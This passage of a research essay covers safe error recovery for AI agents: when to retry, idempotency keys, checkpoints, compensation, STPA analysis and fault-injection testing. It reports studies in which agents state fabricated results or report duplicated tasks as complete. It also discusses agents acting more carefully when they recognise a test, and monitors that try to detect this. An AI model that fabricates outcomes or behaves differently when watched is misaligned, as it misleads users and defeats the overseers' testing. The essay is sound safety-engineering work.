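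Part of that gap may come from how safety is defined. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can hold up an emergency vehicle, and that current safety terminology was not mainly designed for this kind of loss. If engineers count only crashes, they will record the stop as a success.

### The argument that safety devices cause accidents

Even if recovery is neglected, an older debate gives a reason for caution about adding more automatic recovery. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly. Extra safety devices add parts and interactions, so they can cause accidents too.

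*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts one of his examples, the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. In 1968 an American B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Part of its job was to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from an attack. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar station instead, the crash could have produced the kind of false sign of attack that the bomber was there to help rule out.

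The usual reply is that backups and protective devices prevent far more accidents than they cause. Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, argue that several independent channels of communication and decision-making "can produce a highly reliable overall system" (*High reliability organizations*, 2019). Whether the reply holds depends partly on how common false alarms are. Suppose, as a rough example, that a recovery feature prevents a loss in 99 of every 100 real failures but causes an equally bad loss in one of every 1,000 false alarms. It would do more harm than good only if false alarms outnumbered real failures by more than 990 to one.

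Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, and her co-authors think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered redundancy (adding backups) the only engineering remedy. They also think the high-reliability researchers chose easy cases. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Better designs often remove the hazard or slow its effects, while backups and protective systems are among the least effective and most expensive approaches.

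Leveson's position seems the most useful one for AI agents. An agent whose credentials do not let it delete a database does not need a way to recover from deleting one. But designers cannot remove every hazard in advance, and Dulac and colleagues themselves give the example of lifeboats, which help regardless of why the ship sinks. Perrow's argument means that designers should examine the new ways each recovery feature could fail, but it does not justify leaving those features out.

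### Where the neglect lies

The claim that behaviour after an error is neglected is weakest for recovery techniques. Engineers have studied retries, rollback and failover for decades, and agent developers can already buy or download some of them. These techniques are still hard to adapt to agents, because an agent's actions may spread across several companies' systems and no single database can undo them all.

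Evaluations probably did neglect behaviour after an error until recently, but that is now only partly true. At least eight recovery benchmarks appeared in 2026, including SecondChance, and OpenAI now starts some tests at the point of failure. But few tests check what an agent damages while it recovers, whether it notices a mistake that produced no error message, or whether it tells the user. Published results are also hard to follow over time, because OpenAI's section on destructive actions included a reversal score in one system card but not in the next.

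The claim looks strongest for assurance, although there is less evidence in that area. In its sections on destructive actions, OpenAI describes how it trained the models and reports their scores, but does not state what score would be good enough or which recovery actions an agent may take without asking. A safety case would have to connect the scores to a conclusion about a particular use, so that a reader could judge whether preserving the user's work in 57% of hard cases is acceptable for an agent with access to live data.

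Readers cannot tell from public documents how much work companies do in private. In February 2026, the GPT-5.3-Codex card's section on destructive actions described only a test of whether the model avoids them. In April, OpenAI published a reversal score for the same model. The company may already have had that score in February, or it may have run the test only after publishing the first card.

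## Deciding whether to act and making the action reversible

OpenAI's system cards do not state which recovery actions an agent may take without asking. To decide this, a developer has to compare the harm an action could add with the harm it could prevent.

Suppose an agent sends a $500 payment for a supplier's invoice and gets a timeout instead of a confirmation. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and sent a reply that got lost. If the invoice is still unpaid and the agent does nothing, the supplier will charge a $1 late fee. If the first payment went through and the agent pays again, the supplier receives $1,000. Assume for now that nobody can get the extra $500 back.

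### When acting beats holding still

Let *p* be the probability that the situation is one in which acting does harm, which for the invoice means that the first payment went through. *C* is the added harm in that case, and *B* is the harm that acting avoids otherwise. On average, acting adds *pC* of harm and avoids (1 − *p*)*B*. It therefore beats holding still only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 1 and *C* = 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The agent should pay again only if it is more than 99.8% sure that the first payment failed.

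A diagnosis that is right 95% of the time falls well short of this. If the agent looks up the payment and finds nothing, and 5% of such results are wrong, then *p* is 5%, or 25 times the threshold. An agent that paid again after 1,000 such results would avoid $950 in late fees but lose $25,000 on 50 double payments. If a double payment cost only as much as a late fee, the threshold would be 50% and the same diagnosis would be more than accurate enough.

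"95% accurate" can also mean that the lookup gives the right answer for 95% of completed payments and 95% of failed ones. Then *p* also depends on the share of timeouts in which the payment had completed. If that share were 1%, a lookup that found nothing would bring *p* down to about 0.05%, and the agent could safely pay again. If it were more than about 3.7%, *p* would stay above the threshold. After a failure, the harmful situation is often not rare, as with the Cruise pullover, where the car had just hit a pedestrian.

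### When it pays to wait

The agent could also wait for more information. Suppose each second of delay costs *w*, and after *t* seconds the agent learns for certain whether the first payment went through. It can then make the right choice, so its only cost is *wt*. Waiting wins when *wt* is less than both *pC*, the average loss from paying again at once, and (1 − *p*)*B*, the average loss from never paying again. If each second costs one cent, the limits for the invoice are:

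| Chance that the first payment went through | Average loss from paying again now | Average loss from never paying again | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.05 | $1.00 | 5 seconds |
| 0.2% | $1.00 | $1.00 | 100 seconds |
| 5% | $25.00 | $0.95 | 95 seconds |
| 50% | $250.00 | $0.50 | 50 seconds |

Information is worth most near the threshold, where paying again and holding still are about equally costly.

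A lookup is useful only if its result could change the agent's decision. Suppose the first payment is as likely as not to have gone through, and the agent can use a lookup that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a payment went through. If the lookup finds nothing, *p*, the probability that the first payment went through, falls to 5%, which is still far too high to risk paying again. The agent won't retry whatever the result, so it should skip the lookup.

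Acting can also be better than waiting when the danger is growing. Suppose a vehicle is drifting towards an obstacle. Doing nothing causes 100 units of harm, and a correction has a 2% chance of being wrong, which would add 500. Correcting at once then adds 10 units on average. If a person needs ten seconds to take over and each second adds 3 units, waiting adds 30 and the system should act. If the person can take over in two seconds, waiting adds only 6 and is the better choice.

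### When a check finds nothing

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well agents check before they repeat an action. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks while Li injected faults. When a service had carried out the request and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way.

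Li proves that checking cannot fully solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a payment request times out, either because the bank never received it or because it is in a queue and will go through in ten minutes. Until then, every lookup gives the same result in both situations. An agent that would pay again within ten minutes in the first situation will therefore also do so in the second, and the supplier will receive two payments. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can stay in the queue.

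If that time is short and known, waiting works well. When every late request landed after 90 seconds, software that made agents wait two minutes before checking raised the share of runs without a missing or repeated action from 39% to 99%. The average run took less than a minute longer. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 67% with a five-minute wait. With an hour's wait it was 84%, and runs took 50 minutes on average.

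Surprisingly, the strongest models repeated only 13% of actions when they had no way to check them, compared with about 30% when a lookup was available. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. When they had one, they trusted its result even if the late request could not yet appear there. The simulated operator always knew the truth and answered in 15 minutes, which a real operator might not. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so a company might discover a double payment only when it reads its bank statement.

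### What the rule leaves out

The formula depends on *p*, which a system often has little basis for estimating just after a failure. The sensors or software that would supply the estimate may be the parts that failed. In Li's tests, agents received the same timeout message whether or not the request had gone through, and nothing in their first steps afterwards suggested that they could tell the difference.

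Uncertainty about *p* usually favours caution when *C* is much larger than *B*. If the agent thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%, it should use the average, about 2.5%. That is 12 times the threshold, so the agent should not pay again, even though the lower estimate alone would justify it.

The harms are also hard to put on one scale. Late fees and double payments are both sums of money, but a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance and one that drags a pedestrian do different kinds of harm to different people. The comparison doesn't always have to be exact, because only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters. If people disagree about whether a wrong action is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as holding still, their thresholds lie between 0.1% and 1%. At a *p* of 5%, they would all choose to hold still.

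A developer may not want the system to trade off some serious harms at all. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lists every situation consistent with the evidence. It forbids any action that would break a safety condition in even one of them, however unlikely. It uses probabilities only to choose among the remaining options, such as looking something up, waiting, retrying or asking a person. In effect, this sets *C* to infinity for forbidden actions. The rule suits a system that can safely leave a task unfinished, but it could leave a system with no permitted action when every option is dangerous.

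Zhu and colleagues also tested whether advice from a planner helped two language models finish interrupted tasks under this rule. The models completed 30 of 58 tests when they saw the planner's recommended next step and 9 when they saw only the evidence. But in a separate set of 37 scenarios without language models, the planner and three simpler policies each completed 28. A simpler policy may therefore work about as well as the planner, though the study did not compare how well their advice helped the models. The controller also had a complete list of the ways each service could behave, which a developer rarely has for a real bank.

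### What a rollback restores

A developer can also raise the threshold by making *C* smaller. One way is to let the agent return to an earlier state:

1. Before a risky step, the software saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's state.
2. The step fails.
3. The software restores the checkpoint.
4. The agent continues from there.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what such checkpoints contain. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the agent's messages and its progress through the task. Hermes and Cline, two agents that work on users' files, mainly save those files. E2B, which runs agents in isolated virtual machines, saves the machine's files and memory. Restoring a file checkpoint could undo much of the damage from a faulty cleanup script if the checkpoint included the deleted files.

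None of these checkpoints records the bank's state. Suppose the software saves the agent's state after a manager approves the invoice but before the agent pays it. The payment goes through, but the request times out and the software restores the checkpoint. The restored state shows the invoice as approved but unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Wu and colleagues produced such a double payment in LangGraph. The bank had made the payment, but fetching the receipt failed before LangGraph could save the completed step, so the restored agent paid again under the same approval.

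Changing the order of the steps does not solve this. If the agent records the payment before making it, a failure in between leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, with a failure between the two steps. The agent repeated or skipped the action in 90 tasks when it acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

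### Compensating actions

When a rollback cannot undo an effect, the agent may be able to offset it with a *compensating action*, such as a refund for the double payment. *Sagas*, a method that database researchers proposed in 1987, split a long job into steps that each have their own compensating action. *Accompanist* (2026) gives the example of a shop that reserves a product and then takes payment. If the payment fails, the software releases the reservation. In a longer saga, the software usually runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

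A compensating action does not undo every effect of the original action. A refund may carry a fee, and the company may be short of cash until the money returns. Li therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Zhu and colleagues warn that compensating actions can also time out. If a refund request times out and the agent repeats it, the supplier may return both payments, leaving the invoice unpaid again.

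Choosing the compensating action in advance is safer than leaving an agent to work it out after an error. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model may pick the wrong action or give it the wrong details, and that this becomes more likely as retries complicate the transcript. *Mnemosyne* (2026) keeps the original action in the record and adds the compensation as a new entry. It rejects a compensation that would undo something a later step still depends on. For example, an agent can't simply cancel a payment after using its receipt to release goods.

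Designers disagree about whether an agent needs separate permission to compensate for an earlier action. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), permission for an action also covers its compensation if the conditions for the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, would require separate authorisation for compensation. Advance permission makes sense for returning money to the account it came from, because a delay makes the refund harder to get and a mistake does limited harm, but it makes less sense when the compensation deletes data.

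### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* can prevent the second payment instead of compensating for it. The key is a label that stays the same however many times the agent sends the request:

1. The agent sends the payment with a key such as "invoice-1047".
2. The bank stores the key with the result of the payment.
3. The request times out, and the agent sends it again with the same key.
4. If the bank has already made the payment, it returns the stored result. If not, it pays.

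Retrying with the same key prevents a duplicate payment even if the first request arrives late, because the bank will recognise the key and not pay again. A retry limit only caps the number of duplicates.

When Li gave every simulated service this feature, agents used keys in 98% of runs with faults, though no software forced them to. Duplicates from late requests fell from 61% of runs to 9%. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying. Software that attaches the key automatically could prevent both mistakes.

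A key has no effect unless the service recognises it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) attached keys to requests in 12 kinds of task, but only three of the services honoured them. In these tests, which used two small models, duplicates fell only from 53% of runs to 45%. In a later test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, every service honoured the keys. Agents that could do the task when there was no fault then completed it in 97% of runs with a fault, without any duplicates, compared with 33% when only some services honoured the keys.

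Keys did not help when a fault interrupted a job halfway through its changes. On four such tasks, agents did not recover in any run, with or without keys. Checking before each retry led to recovery on one task, where the agent could see which part was complete and had a way to finish the rest.

The table applies the threshold rule to the invoice with each safeguard. The success rates and the $10 refund fee are invented for illustration.

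| Safeguard | Average harm if the first payment went through | Pay again if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only a restored checkpoint | $500 | 0.2% |
| A refund that costs $10 and works nine times in ten | $59 | 1.7% |
| A refund that costs $10 and always works | $10 | 9% |
| A key that the bank honours 99 times in 100 | $5 | 17% |
| A key that the bank always honours | $0 | 100% |

An unreliable refund helps much less than a reliable one, because each of the rare failures still costs $500. If the idempotency key always works, the agent no longer needs to know what happened to the first request.

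### When a restored agent writes a new request

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry carries the same key. An ordinary program can usually reproduce the same request, but an agent restored from a checkpoint writes the request again and may choose a different reference number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a separate payment. In the paper's tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The tests used Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, so the rate could differ for stronger models.

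Ordinary software can avoid this by building the key from the invoice number. A key built from the full text of the request could change with the agent's wording. A key built from only the supplier and the amount would stay the same, but it could block a second, genuine invoice for the same amount.

As another safeguard, Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the earlier result if the request had the same meaning as a logged one, and block the request if the recipient or another important detail had changed. They have not built or tested this, and the second model could misjudge a request.

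In a survey of 12 agent frameworks, Zheng and colleagues found user complaints or official warnings about repeated actions for every one, including emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding an agent does not undo effects outside it. The survey shows that repeated actions affect many designs, but it cannot show how often they occur.

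### When the agent remembers something that is no longer true

Restoring a file can also make an agent's notes about it wrong. Suppose the agent corrects an outdated account number in the invoice file and notes that it has verified the details. Another step fails, and the software restores the old file but keeps the note. The agent then treats the old account number as verified and may pay the wrong person.

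Wu and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with Hermes. The agent removed malicious code from a project, and the cleaned version passed a security check. A restore brought the malicious code back but left the passing result in the agent's memory, so the agent released the project without checking it again.

They also looked for such mismatches after restores in 1,735 runs of five systems:

| What went wrong after the restore | Share of runs |
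|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out some of the agent's internal state | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside the system had changed | 11.4% |
| The agent took a different course when it repeated the work | 67.7% |
| The restored agent had no record of an effect outside the system | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted mismatches that could alter a task's result, so the shares are not rates of harm. The last row is low mainly because few of the tasks affected anything outside the system, and an agent that makes payments all day would be far more exposed. Design also matters. All the cases that combined state from different moments came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different points. E2B, which saves a whole machine at once, had none of these cases and no missing internal state, but it was still exposed to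 changes outside the machine.

Deleting everything the agent learned after the checkpoint would remove false memories, but the agent might then repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the goal, general knowledge and the reasons for earlier failures, but discards claims about the current state. In the invoice example, the agent would remember that it had once found an outdated account number, but not that the file was now correct. The system also returns to the latest checkpoint that avoids the obstacle, to save as much work as possible. Yu and colleagues report that it raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points, which is a measure of completed tasks rather than harm prevented.

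### How much rollback systems achieve

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't help if the agent will make the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to assess 95 failed runs. It classified 35 as runs where restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough, and 56 as runs where the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. Nobody reran the tasks to confirm these results.

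A different approach is to delay the actions that nobody can undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to how reversible it is:

- It lets reversible actions, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, happen at once, and cancels them if the job fails.
- It stores changes that can wait, such as edits to a local file, and applies them when the job is ready to finish.
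- It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the rest of the job has succeeded.

In a test, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that the agent should not send because the job had failed or changed. A saga let 400 through because it could only try to compensate afterwards, and a system that restored checkpoints and retried let 200 through. Two other methods also stopped all 500, but they needed more custom code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct labels, and when the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, 300 of the 500 went out.

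Atomix's advantage over checkpoints was much smaller on ordinary task completion. With faults in 30% of tool calls, far more than a normal system would have, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer service tasks without leaving errors behind. Agents that restored checkpoints completed 16, and agents using six other methods completed 0% to 7% of them. This result alone gives little reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoints, but the email test shows a large difference in irreversible mistakes.

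Delaying the invoice payment would help if a later step, such as checking the delivery, was likely to fail. It would not help if the bank's reply went missing after Atomix released the payment, so the payment would still need a key. In a job with two irreversible payments, the second can also fail after the first succeeds, and no software on the agent's side can make them a single action.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back.

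### Reducing permissions after an error

After an error, an agent is more likely than usual to be acting on a false belief, so a developer could temporarily restrict what it may do. When the payment times out, software outside the model could take these steps:

1. Withdraw the agent's permission to pay that invoice.
2. Leave it able to look up payments and contact a person.
3. Restore the permission when the bank confirms that the first payment failed.

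The agent then could not pay twice, whatever it believed about the first request. If the company needed the agent to keep paying, a temporary limit of $50 per payment would reduce the largest possible loss from one mistaken request from $500 to $50. A ban on all payments would delay payments to other suppliers and might prevent the agent from returning money it had received by mistake. Blocking only the disputed invoice avoids most of these problems.

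No published test appears to measure how much harm such a restriction prevents, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. The restriction would also need to cover every route to the bank, including any stray token like the one the PocketOS agent found, which a gate such as ARGUS might not catch.

A restore can also return permissions the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested approvals valid for only one action. After a restore, the agent again held a used approval and had no record of using it. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it. Records of permissions withdrawn after an error must likewise be kept outside the checkpoint, or restoring the agent could give those permissions back.

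## How to assure behaviour after an error

Idempotency keys, delayed actions and narrower permissions can each reduce the harm that automated recovery adds. Before a company lets an agent repair live systems, it also needs evidence that these safeguards work together, and an argument that the evidence is strong enough for that use.

Suppose a company hosts online shops, and the owner of one shop wants to store the prices of its 100,000 products in cents instead of dollars. An engineer writes a *migration*, a program that changes how a database holds its data. The migration closes the shop, multiplies the prices by 100 in batches of 1,000, and reopens the shop with new software that reads cents. A coding agent runs it at night, and after 40 batches the connection to the database drops.

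The company would like the agent to finish the job by itself. But if the agent starts again from the first product, a $50 item that it has already converted will be priced at $5,000. If it reopens the shop too early, the new software will read the 60,000 unconverted prices as cents and sell a $50 item for 50 cents. The agent could instead keep the shop closed until an engineer takes over, which loses some sales but leaves the prices unchanged.

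### Treating each recovery action as a hazard

An ordinary failure analysis asks what happens if the migration breaks. To find secondary harm, engineers also have to ask what happens if the repair runs. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook*, suits this question because it looks for harmful commands as well as broken parts. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

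1. Define the purpose by naming the losses to prevent. Here they are wrong prices, lost data and a long closure.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who commands what and what information comes back. The engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database returns results and errors.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions*, the commands that could lead to a loss.
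4. Identify the scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command "resume the migration", they look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Takes the migration for complete, never resumes it and reopens the shop | 60,000 products sell at a hundredth of their price |
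| Given when harmful | Restarts from the first product | 40,000 products cost 100 times too much |
| Wrong time or order | Resumes while the database is still working on the interrupted batch | Both runs multiply the same 1,000 prices |
| Wrong duration | Keeps retrying for hours | The shop stays closed and nobody knows why |

For the fourth step, Thomas (2013) notes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when a controller's *process model*, its picture of the system it controls, is wrong. The agent might restart from the first product because it took the error message "migration failed" to mean that no price had changed. Or it might rely on a progress note that it wrote before the connection dropped. A clearer message would help with the first mistake but not the second, which requires a progress record that the database updates together with each batch.

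The other recovery actions, including the cautious ones, also need four rows each. An alert to the engineer doesn't help if it arrives after the shop should have opened, and if the agent sends one for every trivial error, the engineer may start to ignore them.

STPA does not estimate how likely any row is, and it cannot find the hazards of an action that nobody lists. A language model can help draft the rows, but then the drafting tool needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action to such tools. The hazards it identifies include a model call that the tool never logs and a report that the tool emails before its errors are resolved.

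### Turning the rows into requirements

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use STPA to derive requirements for an agent, then turn them into precise rules that software outside the agent enforces. Each rule blocks an action, makes it mandatory, allows it without confirmation, or allows it only after a person confirms it. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting and reveals a colleague's medical appointment in the email explaining why.

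For the migration, the rows lead to five requirements:

| Requirement | Rule | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The database accepts a batch only if the shop is closed, no other run is active and the batch is next in the progress record. | Double conversion |
| Limit on authority | The agent's credential can run the next batch and read prices, and nothing else. | Improvised deletions and restores |
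| Limit on repetition | After two resumptions or 15 minutes, only an engineer can continue. | Endless retries |
| Visible notice | Separate software alerts the engineer at the first failure, whatever the agent does. | A closure that nobody knows about |
| Accurate report | A script counts the converted prices and lists every change. The shop reopens only if the count is 100,000. | A false claim of success |

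The software has to count resumptions outside the agent, or restarting the agent would reset the limit, much as the trim switches reset MCAS.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested agent software by carrying out simulated actions and then losing or delaying the reply. Three simple versions of the software repeated every new alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the receiving system checked the old status as a precondition and refused the second request. But these versions still could not tell, in any of 100 trials, whether the original action had succeeded.

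Xu's full version kept a lasting record of each intended action and, after a failure, looked up what the receiving system had done. It resolved all 100 trials. When Xu switched off only the lookup, the software still produced no duplicates, but every outcome it recorded was uncertain again. In the migration, the precondition would likewise prevent a double conversion, but the agent would have to read the progress record to know where to continue.

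These safeguards slow the system and can leave work unresolved. The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made evidence saves fail, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved. Similarly, a full disk could prevent the migration's report from being saved and keep a correctly converted shop closed. The company should decide beforehand who may reopen the shop in that case.

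### Why the agent should not write the count

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the tools of four agents across 2,100 runs with real files and databases. The agents reached the right result in 45.6% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

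The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Agents fabricated an answer in 6.1% of runs with a locked database and 38.3% of runs with a tool set to return only part of the data. A partial table looks like a normal result, whereas a locked database produces an error. If an agent asks for all converted prices and receives a shortened list, it may confidently report the wrong number.

Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication to 10.8% by using a second model to supervise the agent and code to compare the final answer with the tools' output. An earlier version used a language model to judge whether answers were fabricated, but it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. For a fixed question such as how many prices the migration has converted, a script that queries the database directly avoids both fabrication and the rejection of correct answers, though it needs its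 own check that the query returned every row.

### Choosing which faults to inject

The company cannot take its test results from a model's published scores. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six earlier agent benchmarks, of which only one injects faults, and only partly. The company therefore has to break its own migration, on a copy of the database:

| Type of test | Injected fault | The agent passes if |
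|---|---|---|
| Single | The connection drops after batch 40. | It resumes at batch 41. |
| Single, with an unclear outcome | The database saves batch 41, but the confirmation never arrives. | It reads the progress record and continues at batch 42. |
| Combined | One network failure cuts off both the database and the alert system. | It leaves the shop closed, and a backup channel reaches the engineer. |
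| Repeated | The connection drops after every batch. | It stops after two resumptions. |
| During the recovery | The agent's credential expires while it is resuming. | It reports this and does not look for another credential. |
| Misleading result | A query returns half the prices without an error. | It does not claim that the migration is complete. |

Suppose the engineers identify six kinds of fault and five points at which each could occur. That makes 30 single-fault tests and 435 tests that pair two of those faults. At two minutes each, the paired tests take 14.5 hours. Because an agent may respond differently each time, the engineers may want to repeat each paired test 20 times, which would occupy one machine for 12 days. With more kinds of fault or more exact timings, they would soon have to choose which pairs to test.

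The most useful pairs of faults to test are those that occur together more often, or do more harm, than chance would suggest. Faults with a common cause should therefore come first, followed by faults that affect the recovery, because the system has already used up part of its protection by then. Engineers should also inject faults just before and just after every time limit. On Qantas Flight 72, two spikes did harm only because of the interval between them.

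Some injected faults should also give the agent a reply that looks normal. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes software that injects wrong content, as well as delays and badly formed replies, between an agent and its tools.

### Checking that a test tested something

The engineers should score each run by checking the database. The prices must be right, no other table may have changed, and the report must be true. Such facts are also easier to agree on than descriptions of behaviour. When Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort runs into categories such as "retry loop", the models agreed on 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when they only compared the final answer with the known truth.

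An injected fault may also have no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that Kaynar and colleagues had planned to disrupt. In another 84, the fault meant to shorten the data changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Counting these runs as successful recoveries would make the agent look safer than it is.

When a test feeds an agent false information, it matters whether contrary evidence appears before or after the agent first uses that information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) studied 1,191 runs with faults such as a tool that reports a flight change it never made. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of those runs and afterwards in 27.

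Suppose the agent in the migration reopens the shop after a false report that batch 41 succeeded. If the agent never read the prices, a mandatory check before reopening might solve the problem. If it read them and went ahead anyway, more information won't help, and the software has to block the reopening.

### How much a clean record proves

An agent that has recovered from 300 failures without adding harm may still have a true rate of harm above zero. If each recovery does harm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in *n* recoveries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and smaller for any higher *p*. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 harmless recoveries. This is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,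 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for *n* above 30.

If the agent needs to recover only once in 10,000 tasks, ordinary use provides this evidence very slowly:

| Recoveries without harm | Upper bound on harm per recovery | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 600,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

A company whose agent runs 200,000 migrations a year, with 20 recoveries among them, would need 15 years to accumulate 300 recoveries. It could also describe that record as three million migrations in which no recovery caused harm, which gives a bound of one in a million per migration. Both descriptions are correct, but the bound per migration holds only while failures stay rare. If a faulty network card makes one migration in 100 fail, that bound rises a hundredfold, while the bound per recovery still holds if the new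 failures resemble the earlier ones.

One harmful recovery raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 470 recoveries in total to get back to 1%. If the company changes the agent in response, the earlier runs are no longer evidence about the agent it is using.

Fault injection can produce 300 recoveries in a day, but they may not be independent. Xu's experiment recorded 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, all built from the same 24 cases. If 7,513 independent trials had all been free of harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.04%. If the trials of each case tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 24 independent results, and the bound is about 12%. The company should therefore vary the databases, migrations and error messages instead of repeating one test 300 times.

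The test report should also give results for each kind of fault separately. If there are five kinds and each has 60 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% for each kind. Pooling all 300 runs lowers the bound to 1%, but that figure applies only if real faults occur in the same proportions as in the tests. Adding the five separate bounds would overstate the risk, since all five rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against compounding pessimistic estimates in this way.

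### Faults, models and tests that differ from real use

The proportions can change the result a great deal. If nine in ten injected faults are locked databases and the tenth is a partial result, the rates that Kaynar and colleagues found imply that agents would fabricate an answer in about 9% of runs. If the two faults are equally common in real use, the same agents would fabricate an answer 22% of the time. Records of past failures can help engineers choose realistic proportions, but they do not include faults that have never occurred.

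Updating the model can make old test results obsolete, because an update can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company should keep the model version fixed, repeat the tests before changing it, and record which version produced each result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For an agent, that could mean revising it every few months.

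An agent may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. A copied database with customers called "Test User 1", or a connection that always drops after exactly 40 batches, could reveal the test. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and never does harm in those. Then only about 30 of 300 clean runs provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The bound is about 10% instead of 1%, but the company could not tell this from the results.

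Realistic data and irregular timing make tests harder to recognise, and comparing test runs with logs from real failures may reveal differences in the agent's behaviour. The agent's written reasoning can also help if it mentions that the situation looks like a test, but not all models write down such thoughts. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. None of these methods can prove that an agent has not recognised a test. A database that refuses repeated batches gives firmer protection because it works whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching.

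### A simpler controller that takes over

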